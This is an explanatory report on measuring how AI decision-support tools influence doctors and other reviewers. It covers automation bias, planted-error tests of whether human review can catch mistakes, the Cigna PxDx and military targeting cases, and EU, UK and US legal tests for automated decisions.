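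Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of cases, so the override rate was about 73%. Without advice, they chose that treatment in 8.0% of cases, so the recommendation raised matching by 18.8 percentage points. Many who did not follow it chose a neighbouring option on the grid, for example by accepting the fluid recommendation but changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, a neighbouring option was far more likely than a more distant one to be one that a panel of five specialists had rated best.

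With this partial acceptance, 56.3% of physicians' choices were among the best, compared with 47.1% unaided, although the improvement was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the single recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, an effect that a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not record.

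### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Where the correct answer is known, researchers can measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians and CORA, a language model that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then revise. The results produce two rates:

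adoption of good advice = 110 changed to the right answer ÷ 171 cases in which the physician was wrong and CORA was right = 64.3%

resistance to bad advice = 31 kept the right answer ÷ 48 cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong = 64.6%

A hospital needs to measure both how often users accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. Perfect reliance would put both rates at 100%. Someone who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored the software would score the reverse.

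Neither rate covers the 44 cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, where agreement could have given false reassurance. Presenting the rates as a pair also hides that there were 171 chances to gain from CORA and only 48 to lose. The second rate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). These rates can't be calculated for the dose adviser unless experts agree on which doses are right.

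Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no control group that reconsidered without seeing CORA, so reconsidering alone may explain part of the rise.

### Planted errors and automation bias

Good tools are seldom wrong, so an ordinary trial offers few chances to observe automation bias. Experimenters therefore plant errors in the advice. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

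| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy was 37 to 60 points higher when the suggestion was right, but part of that gap could come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. The table doesn't show how accurate they would have been on their own.

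In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marking but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, the lack of change among the most experienced could easily be luck.

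A baseline without advice also prevents the common mistake of attributing to the advice errors that people would have made unaided. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers suspected something in 23 of 30 readings with a false marking, but they had already done so in 11 of 30 without it. The marking therefore accounts for a net rise of 12 readings, about half of the 23.

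Automation bias also includes failing to act because the software raised no alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, and calls following wrong advice a commission error. To test for both, the hospital would need simulated cases in which the scan reader misses a stroke and others in which it flags a healthy scan. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. A hospital that trained its doctors only to catch the software's errors might replace automation bias with algorithmic aversion.

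### What changes people's responses

Asking doctors to decide before they see the advice gives them a view to defend and gives the hospital a record of it, but the advice still influences them. Doctors in Festor and colleagues' study changed the doses they had written down in almost half of the cases, and CORA's users gave up 17 of 48 correct first answers. Neither study randomly varied the order, so they cannot show how much worse the results would have been if the advice had come first. A hospital could measure the difference by randomly assigning doctors to see the advice either before or after they decide.

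Sivaraman and colleagues also tested advice meant to leave more of the thinking to the doctor, which listed either two or three options to consider or one to three to avoid. Physicians made the best choices less often with options to consider (47.9%) or options to avoid (42.9%) than with a single recommendation (56.3%), though only the difference for options to avoid was statistically significant. Some physicians disliked receiving contradictory options, and others wanted to know what to do rather than what to avoid.

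Explanations of AI advice have had disappointing results. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, listing the five measurements that counted most towards the patient's classification added nothing to the effect of the recommendation. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to whether they followed the advice, which is a good reason not to measure influence with a questionnaire. In the simulated ward, doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses looked longer at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look longer at the explanations on it.

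Citations can even make errors more convincing. When physicians judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted good advice in 76.9% of cases, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But they resisted bad advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they did not. The numbers are small and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a doctor who reads the sources will catch a mistake.

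Time pressure probably increases reliance on advice, but these experiments provide little evidence on this. Festor and colleagues set their doctors no time limit, and Nagendran and colleagues' doctors took about 80 seconds per patient, with no alarms or waiting relatives. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check, which would make a rushed doctor more likely to defer. The hospital should therefore measure influence separately on night shifts.

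The findings on experience depend on the task. Inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in both radiology experiments, whereas Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and closeness to the recommended dose. Experience may help more in recognising a wrong reading of a scan than in choosing a sepsis dose, on which even senior doctors disagree. Junior doctors in the simulated ward were also more likely than senior ones to ask for a second opinion (70% versus 28%), which may have protected some of their patients.

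Inexperienced people also have more to gain from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, language-model support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Gains among experts were not statistically significant. A hospital that withheld advice from junior staff to protect them from errors in the advice would also lose this benefit.

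### Influence and benefit

Strong influence can help or harm, depending on how good the advice is. CORA's users had 171 chances to correct a mistake and 48 to be misled. If the same physicians, with the same rates of adoption and resistance, used a worse system that reversed those numbers, they would correct about 31 mistakes and make about 61 new ones. Their accuracy would fall, although their reliance would be just as appropriate by both measures.

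In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared the performance of people working with AI to that of people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

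Combining people with AI beat both alone, by 0.46, when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

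A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the software is wrong. This suggests the hospital should test doctors and the scan reader separately before combining them. The averages are a weak guide to any particular tool, because results varied greatly between experiments and the systems tested date from 2023 or earlier.

Most of those experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although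 the 95% credible interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the pattern. The hospital could still easily tell doctors what later tests showed about the scans they read. Giving useful feedback on sepsis doses is much harder, since a patient's survival is weak evidence about one dose among dozens.

Randomised trials of language models have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two trials of GPT-4 with written cases. Among 50 physicians making diagnoses, access to the model raised reasoning scores by 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), although *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the model did well alone. Among 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients, access raised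 scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The small gain in diagnosis could mean that physicians ignored the model, or that it improved some answers and worsened others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring how far the model changed physicians' answers.

The benefit is less clear in ordinary clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2026 trial in 16 Kenyan facilities that randomly gave language-model support to about half of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the support and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the support, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failures were so rare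 that even a worthwhile improvement in decisions might not have shown up in this measure.

Free-text advice also makes influence harder to measure, because there is no single answer for a decision to match. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. The classifier did little better than chance, which is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. This result does not rule out influence in individual cases, because a classifier detects only differences that recur across many notes.

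A randomised trial of the dose adviser could measure both influence and benefit, but benefit would take much longer to measure. A single hospital could detect a 40-point rise in matching within a few months, whereas detecting a fall in mortality would take a joint trial with dozens of other hospitals. The early result cannot show that the adviser saves lives, but if it shows that the advice doesn't change orders, a longer trial would be pointless because the advice could not affect survival.

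## Checking whether human reviewers can correct the system

If the dose adviser's recommendations change at least 400 of every 1,000 orders, some of those changes will be mistakes unless a doctor notices them. Most organisations rely on human review to catch these mistakes, in which a person examines the system's output before or after it takes effect. A signature shows that a review took place, but not that the reviewer could have corrected the output.

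### Four conditions

A reviewer needs the competence to judge the case, information beyond the system's output, enough time, and the authority to change the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, uses a similar test in *Meaningful human involvement*. It looks for a person with the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter a decision before it takes effect.

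| Condition | What it means for the dose adviser | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The doctor can choose a safe dose without the software | The doctor's results on past cases with the software's output hidden |
| Information | The doctor can examine the patient and notice what the electronic record leaves out | A log of what the doctor opened or examined before signing |
| Time | The doctor has about as long as an unaided decision takes | The spread of times per case, beside the times for unaided decisions |
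| Authority | The doctor can change the dose before the nurse gives it, and suffers no penalty for doing so | The orders doctors changed, what happened to each, and the targets managers set |

A review can fail because a single condition is missing, and authority is the easiest one to grant on paper and take away in practice. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, who reviewed cases as a doctor for the US health insurer Cigna. Day said she found the wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected it, but said that managers didn't want to hear about such mistakes and told her to work faster. Nurses made these errors, but a reviewer who finds errors in software's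 output could face the same pressure.

### Time available and time needed

A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, without breaks. This may be enough for some tasks. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors took about 80 seconds to prescribe for a patient when all the data were on a computer screen. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation (advance approval for an expensive treatment) and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Day recalls colleagues complaining that they could not do a good job in four minutes, according to a copy of Rucker and Armstrong's article on the website of the doctors' group PNHP.

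The hospital should therefore time its own doctors on a sample of cases with the software's output hidden. If an unaided decision takes six minutes, a reviewer with two minutes per case cannot judge all 240 cases independently. The hospital would need three reviewers to allow six minutes per case.

An average of two minutes could also mean one minute on each of 200 cases and seven on each of the other 40. That might be a sensible way to spend the shift if the 40 are the difficult ones, so the hospital needs the individual times as well as the average. A very short time, such as five seconds, is stronger evidence of a cursory review than a long time is of a careful one, because a file can stay open while the doctor answers the phone.

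### Planted errors

The most direct test is to show reviewers some outputs known to be wrong and count how many they correct. The hospital can use simulated patients, or past cases with known outcomes, so that a missed error harms nobody. To test reviewers of the scan reader, the hospital could display old scans of confirmed strokes without a flag. For the dose adviser, it could include clearly dangerous doses, as Festor and colleagues did in their simulated ward.

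Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a share, is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. A hospital that wants its reviewers to catch at least 80% can't tell from this test whether they do.

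The formula also treats the 60 results as independent. If six doctors reviewed ten errors each, five could have caught nine each and the sixth none, and the total would still be 45. The sixth doctor's patients would then have no protection from the system's errors.

The test should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. Suppose it includes 240 correct outputs and the reviewers wrongly change 12 of them, or 5%. If the hospital applies both rates to a month of 1,000 real cases in which the system is wrong 40 times, it can expect the reviewers to correct 30 errors and introduce 48. The review is worthwhile only if the errors it removes are considerably more harmful than the ones it adds.

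Reviewers will probably do better in the test than on the ward. In this example, one output in five is wrong during the test, compared with one in 25 in real use, and people who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. The hospital can make the test more realistic by hiding a few errors among many correct past cases, though the test would then take longer. The hospital should not make the live system fail more often to keep staff alert. Bainbridge calls this a mistake in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) because operators would stop trusting the computer.

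### Override rates near zero

Planted errors are useful partly because the override rate is so hard to interpret. It mixes the quality of the system with the quality of the review:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs changed

Two invented hospitals can have the same rate for opposite reasons. In both, reviewers leave every correct output alone.

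| | Excellent system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, mostly absent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 2% |
| Overrides per 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors that take effect | 0 | 98 |

The 0.2% override rate could reflect either an accurate system or reviewers who approve outputs without checking them. Planting errors in the outputs would quickly show which explanation applies at each of the two hospitals. An independent check of a random sample of accepted outputs would also work, but the sample would need to be large to find the occasional error in a good system. Setting a target for overrides would not help, since staff could meet it by changing correct outputs.

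### Job applications

The ICO examined how over 30 employers used automated recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026. It published its findings on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

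In one of the ICO's case studies, human review was inadequate mainly for rejected candidates. Software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as fully automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them. The same manager may review green candidates properly, so a single description of the review would not fit both groups.

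The workload helps explain why managers do this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles. Spending two minutes on each would take one person 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The ICO accepts that efficiency and consistent review can conflict, and says employers can either give every candidate a meaningful review or automate the decision openly and provide the legal safeguards that apply.

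These findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit. The ICO named no employers and did not study outcomes, so the findings do not show how many good candidates missed out on a job. An employer could investigate this by deliberately attaching false red scores to old applications from people who later did well in the job and counting how often managers overrule those scores.

### Insurance claims

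The times reported at Cigna are far below two minutes. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, a target Cigna set for a different kind of decision, the same requests would have taken 20,000 hours.

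The system, called PxDx, compares each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects payment, not care. The company says in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx seems closer to the dosing chart than to the scan reader, because people wrote its list. But a doctor who has not opened the file lacks the information to correct a denial, whatever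 kind of software proposed it.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it on grounds of cost, saying that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He also noted that patients can appeal. This is a serious argument, but it depends on patients appealing, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the medical record and found the test justified.

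The lawsuit over PxDx in California is unresolved. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a judge let some claims proceed in 2025 because Cigna required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge also accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable running into 2027.

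### Military targets

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, and checking only that the target was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). The journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers (The Washington Times, 2024).

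The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that they use no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. They described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

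The 20-second figure comes from one person, and the IDF replied by describing what its rules require, not how long the checks took, so both accounts could be accurate. If the reports of such short reviews are right, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tiredness could explain them. Logs of the time spent and the intelligence opened for each target would be much better evidence than either account.

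We can learn less about review from figures on the US war with Iran in 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later settled at 300 to 500 a day. The later pace means one target every three to five minutes, but many people can check targets at the same time, and some may have checked them before the war. The Pentagon declined to comment on the performance of Maven, its AI targeting system. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces involved, said that people always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

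Cooper's statement addresses authority but not the other three conditions. A US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on February 28 killed over 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it is unclear whether AI played a role, and that officials thought human error more likely. According to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. A reviewer relying on those maps could have approved the target even after an hour of review.

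The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that people must keep control and judgement over military uses of AI that put lives at risk. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China made a much narrower joint commitment. They affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their commitment does not cover conventional air strikes. An officer who approves an air strike in 20 seconds, without access to the underlying intelligence, formally controls the decision but has little chance to exercise the judgement that the Red Cross asks for.

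### Two arguments against relying on reviewers

Bainbridge's argument about factories and aircraft applies to most human review. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators have to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs, but their skills fade without practice and they no longer have a detailed picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.

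Bainbridge cites research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A more basic problem arises when a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to then check whether the computer's decisions are right.

This last step is too strong for the hospital, because a doctor may be worse than the dose adviser at weighing 48 measurements and still notice that a patient has too much fluid in the body. The argument about skills is harder to answer, because a doctor who has accepted the adviser's doses for a year will have had little practice at choosing doses when an unusual patient arrives. The scan reader is less of a problem, as long as doctors keep reading every scan themselves. Bainbridge suggests regular periods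 of manual work or practice on simulators, and adds that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms without fixing them. The reviewer's presence creates a false sense of security, and the reviewer then takes the blame for errors that the agency and its supplier could have prevented. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

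The evidence on automation bias supports the first part of Green's argument, but reviewers who catch 75% of dangerous doses still protect a lot of patients. The hospital would make the mistake Green describes if it bought a worse adviser because it assumed reviewers would catch every dangerous dose.

### Selective review

The main alternative to reviewing everything is to review fewer cases properly. The system escalates some cases to a person, such as unusual or high-stakes ones, and people also check a random sample of the rest. The Swedish mammography trial gives this approach some support, because radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings when only the highest-risk examinations got a second reading. But at least one radiologist still read every examination in the trial, whereas under fully selective review some examinations would have no human reader.

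Take the reviewer with 240 cases again. Six minutes on each of 40 escalated cases and 40 random ones would fill the shift and leave 160 cases unreviewed. Suppose a six-minute review catches 90% of errors and a two-minute review catches 50%. If *q* is the share of all errors that fall among the escalated cases, selective review catches

0.9 × [*q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*)]

of the errors on average, because the random sample covers a fifth of the other 200 cases. This is more than 50% when *q* is above about 0.44. With 12 errors in the shift, selective review would catch between eight and nine if nine of them were among the escalated cases, but only three or four if two of them were. Brief review of every case would catch six either way.

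The choice therefore depends largely on whether the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. A scan-reading system that misses small strokes at the back of the brain but reports high confidence would not escalate those scans. Selective review also gives reviewers mostly the hardest cases, as Bainbridge would predict, although the random sample provides some practice on ordinary ones.

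The hospital can estimate *q* from past cases with known answers and measure the two catch rates by planting errors. If selective review looks better, the hospital could randomly assign shifts to either method and have independent experts count the errors that remain in a sample of all cases, including unreviewed ones. Testing the doctors without the software at the start and again six months later would show whether their skills had faded. Assessing Green's concern requires evidence of what the hospital does when reviewers fail the test. The test has served its purpose if the hospital then improves the review or withdraws the software, but Green's criticism applies in full if it changes neither and still cites the doctor's signature as a safeguard.

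## Applying the legal tests for automated decisions

A reviewer's signature can also determine which law applies. Most laws on automated decisions depend more on how much of the decision a person still makes than on how the software works. A rejected loan applicant may have a right to an explanation and an appeal if software made the decision alone, but not if a loan officer made it with the software's help.

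Suppose a lender uses a credit agency's software, trained on past borrowers' repayments, to score each loan applicant and recommend approval or refusal. A loan officer makes every final decision and follows 98% of the recommendations. The lender's decisions count as automated under some laws but not others, and the 98% rate alone is seldom enough to determine whether they do.

### The European Union

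Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a general ban on such decisions. The ban does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

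In December 2023, the Court removed much of the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any lender that employs a loan officer. The case, C-634/21, is known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

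The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because they would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

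The SCHUFA ruling therefore puts duties on the company that produces the score as well as on the lender. But the Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. It also left open whether an officer who reads the whole file and then agrees with the score has drawn strongly on it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would keep the word "solely" but turn the ban into a list of permitted cases. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, so a lender should check which text applies on the date of each decision.

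The AI Act's broad definition of an AI system includes both hospital tools, but the Act has a separate test for its stricter duties. It lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts job applications into a standard format could be exempt.

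Under the EU AI Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk no matter how carefully the loan officer reviews its scores. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them in its omnibus package.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test has been in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, so a lender's decision is more likely to count as solely automated if it relies heavily on a credit score.

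Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful in the UK if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A UK lender that admits its decisions are automated therefore takes on extra duties but does not usually break the law, so it has less reason to pretend that a person reviews them.

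The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would fall outside this definition if an official could have intervened, even if they never looked at the case. Under the general test, an unused opportunity is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

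The regulator, the ICO, gives its interpretation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), updated on 31 March 2026. This guidance was still a consultation draft in June 2026, and the ICO plans to keep its older guidance available until it finalises the new one. Ministers can make regulations stating that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without a new act of Parliament.

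### California

California's privacy regulator repeatedly narrowed its test while drafting it. According to National Law Review, its 2023 proposal covered systems that facilitate human decisions "in whole or in part". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text* (2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. Technology met the last condition if it was a "key factor" in the decision. The agency's example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor. This draft would have covered the invented lender if its officer relied mainly on the score, even if the officer carefully reviewed every file.

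In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which it defined as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the three-part definition of human involvement. The reviewer has to:

- know how to "interpret and use the technology's output" to make the decision;
- "review and analyze" the output and any other relevant information;
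- have "the authority to make or change the decision" on the basis of that analysis.

This revision took many decision-support systems out of scope. A score can now be the most important factor in a decision without the rules applying, provided the reviewer meets all three conditions. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to concentrate on a higher-risk use, make the rules simpler to implement and bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the decisions covered. StateScoop reported that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups had urged the agency not to over-regulate AI.

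The agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to give notice before using it and explain on request how it affected a decision. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds that they must usually offer a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

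### New York City

New York City's hiring law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi, 2025, *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*). Employers must commission a yearly bias audit of such a tool and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

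The city's rules limit "substantially assist" to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the score the same weight as the interview. A rejected candidate has almost no way to find out whether the recruiter gave the two equal weight.

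### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered a system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", such as a decision about a job or a loan. It was replaced before anyone had to comply with it. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

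The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

In California, a system falls outside the rules if an employee properly reviews each case before the decision. Colorado instead requires a lender whose system materially influences decisions to offer human review after a refusal, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The lender must also explain the system's role within 30 days of refusing a loan.

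When the legislature passed the new law, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that it would apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delayed it. Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in late November.

The state's detailed rules were still an interim draft in October 2026. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August version offered two possible standards for material influence, both with a presumption that the business could rebut. The October version adopted one of them. Crenshaw (2026) describes this standard in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The state presumes material influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output that concerns the applicant and is "consistent with the outcome". The business can rebut this by showing, for example,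 that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained officer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, although the law requires the output to affect the outcome. The objection is correct about measurement, since agreement can be high even when a tool changes few decisions, as it was with the scan reader.

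A presumption only determines who must produce evidence. The lender can hide the score from its officer in a random sample of cases and measure how the officer's decisions change, but a rejected applicant cannot. Agreement with the score is therefore a reasonable basis for the presumption, as long as regulators accept good evidence to the contrary. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

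### Clinical software in the United States

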